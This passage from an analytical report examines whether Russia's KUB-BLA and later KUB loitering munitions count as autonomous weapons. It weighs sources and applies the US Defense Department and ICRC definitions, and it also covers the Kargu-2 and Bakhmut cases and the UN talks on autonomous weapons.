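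Khomenko lists three modes for the KUB-2-2E, which went on show in early 2026. The drone can fly to preset coordinates, an operator can steer it by live video, or it can use "autonomous optical-electronic targeting". He takes the third mode to imply onboard AI and writes that the drone is marketed as having "AI-enabled guidance", but he does not explain what the AI does. He was relaying the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, so his description of the third mode is at least two steps removed from the manufacturer. The description could mean that the drone searches for a target, or only that it follows one after an operator has marked it.

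A Russian account of the KUB-2 supports the second meaning. In Звезда's *Дроноводы объяснили уникальность барражирующего боеприпаса «КУБ-2»* (2026), published on 31 October, the Defence Ministry says that an onboard system with "elements of artificial intelligence" lets the drone lock on to and hit a target by itself. According to the article, the operator first marks the object through a high-resolution camera. If jamming then cuts the video, the drone completes the attack using the specified image or coordinates. An operator with the call sign Surgut says that jamming makes the picture "a little" worse and that his crew mostly attacks vehicles, troop quarters and the dugouts of Ukrainian drone pilots.

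In this account, at least, the ministry uses "AI" to mean target lock. It might have understated how much the software does, but it had little reason to, since it was boasting about the drone. The wording is also close to that of the 2019 KUB-BLA announcement, in which the target could be given as coordinates or an image. In 2026 "image" meant an object that an operator had marked. This modestly supports Allen's reading of the 2019 sentence, even if the drones Russia flew in 2022 lacked the necessary camera.

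### The KUB-10ME

The boldest claims are about the KUB-10ME, but little in them comes from its maker. On 9 August 2026 Lushnikov, the head of Kalashnikov, said that the drone had a reworked airframe, a range of over 100 km, an 11 kg warhead and a homing seeker "with elements of artificial intelligence", but he did not explain what the AI does. Белкин (2026), in *Глава "Калашникова" Лушников анонсировал поставки "Куб-10МЭ" в зону СВО*, quotes him and reports that deliveries to the army had begun.

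Range alone could justify such a seeker. Over flat ground, a control station with a 10-metre mast has a direct line of sight to a drone 100 km away only while the drone is above roughly 450 m. When the drone dives below that height, the operator loses the picture unless another aircraft relays the signal. Software that can keep tracking a marked target for the last few seconds is then useful even if it never chooses one. Kalashnikov pairs the KUB-10ME with the Skat 350M as a relay. In *Kalashnikov's Kub-10ME loitering munition 'soon to appear on frontline'*, Rozouvan (2026) considers it unclear whether the drone needs the relay to reach its full range.

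Российская газета goes much further than Lushnikov, saying that modernised KUB drones have a "free hunter" mode in which they scout an assigned square and immediately destroy any target they detect. This description suggests an autonomous weapon but does not establish that the drones are one. The newspaper does not attribute the sentence to Kalashnikov, and "free hunting" is an old air-force expression for a pilot's search for targets of opportunity, which an operator watching a video could also carry out. The same article says that the relay sends the operator pictures from the seeker almost until impact. The newspaper is also not a careful technical source. It says the modernised drones have quiet electric motors, whereas Rozouvan observes that pictures of the KUB-10ME appear to show a two-cylinder piston engine.

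Ukrainian state-backed media have the opposite incentive, to make Russian weapons look unimpressive. In *Russia's New Tactical KUB-10ME Drone Raises Questions*, written for UNITED24 Media, Kohanets said the drone looked more like an incremental upgrade of the KUB-2 than a new design. More usefully, he noted that near-identical messages appeared in TASS, RT, Lenta.ru and other Russian outlets within two days of the press release, so their agreement adds little to what Kalashnikov had already claimed. He also found no public images of the drone in combat.

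Limited evidence of combat use has since appeared. In September, when the KUB-10ME was shown in South Africa, Lenta.ru's *«КУБ-10МЭ» «Калашникова» представили в ЮАР* (2026) repeated that its optical system allows it to hit moving targets. On 20 November, 24 Канал cited a report by Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian official, that Russian forces had begun using the drone at the front. The outlet cautioned that the drone's real capabilities still needed confirmation. Beskrestnov's report corroborates that the drone is in use, but not that its seeker works as advertised or chooses targets.

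### Why the later models do not settle what flew in 2022

Even if the KUB-10ME does select its own targets, that would not make it more likely that the drones that fell on Kyiv did. Kalashnikov would advertise AI in 2026 whether or not it had built AI into the smaller KUB-BLA seven years earlier. The models share a name, but the KUB-10ME has a different seeker and warhead and apparently a different kind of engine. Even a recognition system found in a later KUB-BLA could be a later addition, since Lushnikov was still talking about improving the drone's navigation in November 2023.

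The KUB-2E is more informative, because Kalashnikov presented it in 2025 as a drone that strikes preset coordinates, with a camera as an extra. If the KUB-BLA could already recognise targets in 2022, it would be strange for the company to promote its successor that way. But export versions sometimes lack features of the domestic version, so this is only modest evidence that the KUB-BLA lacked such software.

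## Does the KUB-BLA count as an autonomous weapon?

A KUB-BLA that flies to coordinates someone has typed in is not an autonomous weapon under either the US Defense Department's definition or that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). If it instead searches an area for a kind of vehicle and strikes what it finds without anyone approving the strike, it is an autonomous weapon under both. The two definitions can lead to different answers when soldiers choose a group of vehicles and leave the drone to pick one of them.

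### The two definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs how the American military develops and uses these weapons, calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only what an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets and steer the final approach, as long as the operator decides which of them to attack.

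Under the US directive, an operator can select a single vehicle or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but choosing a model of tank is not enough. In the Popular Mechanics account of the KUB-BLA, the operator gives the drone a picture of an M-ATV. By the directive's standard, that operator has chosen only a type of target, so a drone that then attacks any M-ATV it comes across is autonomous.

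The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also treats a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention, but explains in more detail how that happens. After a person activates the weapon, sensor readings trigger the strike when they match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Software that only navigates, or locks on to a target defined in advance, does not make a weapon autonomous.

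The ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons, while the US directive excludes them. The two definitions also differ on weapons that find their target after launch, which matters more for the KUB-BLA. The Pentagon classes these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The ICRC makes no such exception.

Suppose a scout spots three tanks in a field. The crew loads a picture of that tank model into a drone, which switches on its camera just above the field and dives at the first match. The crew chose the group of tanks, so the Pentagon could call the drone semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's definition it is probably autonomous, because a match with a general profile triggers the strike and the crew does not know which tank the drone will hit, or whether it will hit a tractor that looks like one.

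The two documents also have different purposes. The directive determines which weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but it bans none of them. The previous version did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", according to CSIS's 2022 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

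The American wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

### Which facts would decide the matter

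The table applies the two definitions to the four ways in which a drone can reach its target.

| How the drone reaches its target | US Defense Department | ICRC | What would put the KUB-BLA here |
|---|---|---|---|
| It flies to coordinates | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | People enter the position of every target |
| It locks on to an object that an operator marks | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | It has a camera and a video link |
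| It recognises a target and a person approves the strike | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | It has recognition software but cannot strike without approval |
| It chooses a target and strikes | Autonomous | Autonomous | It has recognition software and can strike without approval |

Most of the evidence about the drones Russia flew in 2022 points to the first row. But the US definition concerns what a weapon *can* do, and the directive requires senior review of weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. If the KUB-BLA had an autonomous mode that Russia never switched on, it would be an autonomous weapon by that standard, even if every drone that fell on Kyiv had flown to coordinates. The ICRC similarly mentions existing weapons with "modes that function in this manner". The combat record alone therefore cannot settle the classification, though the drone's software or operating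 manual might.

### Why AI is a separate question

Allen wrote in the CSIS commentary that a weapon can be autonomous without advanced AI if a military is willing to delegate decisions to it. The radar-seeking Harpy of the 1980s fits both definitions when it strikes without approval, because its operators have chosen a kind of signal but not a particular radar. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any military has fielded it that way. Kahn traces the idea back to a winged missile of the 1960s that searched for anti-aircraft radars.

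By contrast, the KUB-2 would not count as autonomous under either definition if its AI only follows an object that an operator has marked, as the Russian Defence Ministry's account suggests.

AI still matters to the legal argument. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand or predict what a weapon will attack, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and therefore already unlawful. It thinks machine learning makes this unpredictability more likely, especially if the software can change after activation. AI also widens the range of possible targets. According to the ICRC, today's autonomous weapons typically attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. A camera with good recognition software could be used to look for trucks or people in a city.

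Under the ICRC's legal test, a KUB-BLA commander would then have to judge before launch whether every strike the drone might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. A drone that searches for 15 minutes at 80 km/h travels 20 km, so if its camera covered a strip 200 m wide, it would search up to 4 square kilometres. The commander would need good reason to believe that only a lawful target there could trigger an attack. That might be possible over open fields with a few tanks, but it is hard to imagine in central Kyiv.

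### Does it matter which mode the drone used?

Some campaigners see a danger in loitering munitions whatever the KUB-BLA's exact mode. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told Kahn in March 2022 that a human operator still made the targeting decision with these weapons, but that "it is easy to remove that". This concern applies whether or not the AI claim about the KUB-BLA is true. Coyle also said that without regulation it was unclear where the red lines were.

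Coyle had some support from the industry. Dagan Lev Ari of UVision, an Israeli maker of loitering munitions, said the company did not want its weapons to attack by themselves but was adding target recognition to help operators decide. Once a drone can propose a target, letting it strike without approval may require only a software change. Armies also have a reason to make that change. Allen, who was sceptical about the KUB-BLA, expected jamming to push Russia towards greater autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone is of little use without its radio link.

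How easy it is to remove the operator depends on the drone, though. If the KUB-BLA had no camera, as several later sources say, it could not have found a target without an operator's coordinates. To remove the operator, Russia would have had to add a sensor, a suitable processor and trained software, which comes close to building a new weapon. Coyle's warning therefore applies much better to the KUB-2 than to the KUB-BLA, which prompted it. A rule based on how easily someone could remove the operator might also cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent computer, and inspectors would struggle to enforce it because an army can change the software quickly.

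### Can a person approve each strike and still not be in control?

Bode and Watts accept that most loitering munitions are not clearly autonomous weapons, because a person rather than a sensor reading triggers the use of force. But they argue that human control over specific targeting decisions can become "more nominal than meaningful". As these weapons fly farther and stay up longer, it becomes harder to predict where, when and whom they will strike. Bode and Watts also worry that armies have been setting precedents for acceptable human control by buying and using weapons, with little open debate.

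They therefore call for binding international rules. States would have to ensure that a human directly assesses each targeting decision in real time, and limit how long and over what area such weapons can operate. The rules would ban machine learning from the targeting functions of loitering munitions, keep those that work autonomously out of populated areas, and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

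Nobody outside the armies concerned has the evidence to show how much control operators really have. Bode and Watts say that public information limits what they can conclude about the quality of that control. Useful evidence would include how long operators take over each proposed target and how often they reject one. If they reject one in five, their review clearly affects which targets are attacked. If they accept everything within two seconds, the review may be a formality, although very good software would also lead to few rejections.

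Bode and Watts's argument is also hard to apply to a KUB-BLA that flies to coordinates. The drone doesn't propose targets that a tired operator might approve without checking, and the people who chose the target may have had plenty of time. But if the drone has no camera, nobody can use it to see that a bus has stopped beside the target during a 15-minute flight. By their standard of real-time assessment, the simplest version might do worse than one with a video link, even though it isn't autonomous under either official definition. Artillery crews have long faced the same difficulty, usually with much shorter flight times.

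### Does calling it a killer robot confuse the debate?

Allen called it irresponsible of other outlets to repeat WIRED's story without its caveat about how Russia had used the drone. He also pointed out that Javelin and Stinger missiles home in on heat without qualifying as autonomous weapons, and dozens of militaries have used such systems for decades. Classifying a drone as a killer robot because of an ambiguous advertisement would make the category depend on how manufacturers write their brochures. That would be a poor basis for a treaty, which has to separate weapons that choose targets from weapons that follow them. The vocabulary is already unsettled, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

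Campaigners can answer that good evidence tends to arrive late. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by Gerald Mako, observes that a weapon working without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. If people wait for proof, the weapons may be common by the time it arrives. Allen himself warned in 2022 that Russia had the intent and probably the means to deploy autonomous weapons, and later reports about the V2U suggest he was right.

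That is a good argument for raising the alarm early, but it doesn't justify using this drone as the example. In March 2022, campaigners could have given the same warning using the Harpy, which had existed for decades, or the Lancet, which Kalashnikov had advertised as able to find and hit a target autonomously.

### Two other disputed "firsts"

The Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, became famous in 2021 through a report to the UN Security Council about fighting in Libya the year before. In the main passage, quoted by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, UN experts wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces. They added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to the operator, a capability they called "fire, forget and find".

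Kahn reported this as a UN conclusion that a Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously, but the passage is less definite. The "or" leaves open which weapon carried out the attacks, and the sentence about programming describes what the Kargu-2 could do rather than a particular strike. The passage also doesn't mention any deaths. STM denies that the drone can select targets on its own, though it has obvious reasons to deny this after a UN report. Still, the experts stated that the weapon could attack without a link to its operator, which is more than any official body appears to have said about the KUB-BLA.

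The third case became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The test reportedly took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones cut their communications, searched with onboard AI and attacked without anyone approving the strikes. If that is accurate, they were autonomous weapons under both definitions.

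The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He described a particular mission and the mode the drones were in, which is much better evidence about how they chose their targets than a wreck or a brochure. The evidence about the deaths is weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, people flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On a busy front line, something else could have killed the soldiers.

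Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story. The developer is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and, according to Small Wars Journal, is unlikely to do so. However, the account is somewhat more believable because it is awkward for a Ukrainian developer to describe something that Ukraine says it does not do.

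Of the three cases, the Bakhmut test has the strongest evidence that software chose the targets, and the KUB-BLA has the weakest. Whether any of them could count as a first for autonomous weapons depends on the definition. The ICRC's definition includes mines, which were killing people without a human decision about each victim long before any of these cases.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, but as of December 2026 no treaty specifically on them is in force. In 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate one based on the expert group's draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, although in another United Nations transcript Turkey's delegate described the talks as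 only at "the threshold of consensus". A review conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists for 16–20 November, was to decide what should follow. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had urged states to agree there on a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia has long been among the main opponents. Kahn listed it in 2022 with the US, the UK, Israel and India as opposing any restrictions, Allen called it a "stubborn obstructionist", and in August 2026 Mako still counted it among the major powers that resist binding rules. The expert group works by consensus, so Russia could have blocked the September report. It did not, but accepting the report does not commit it to a treaty.
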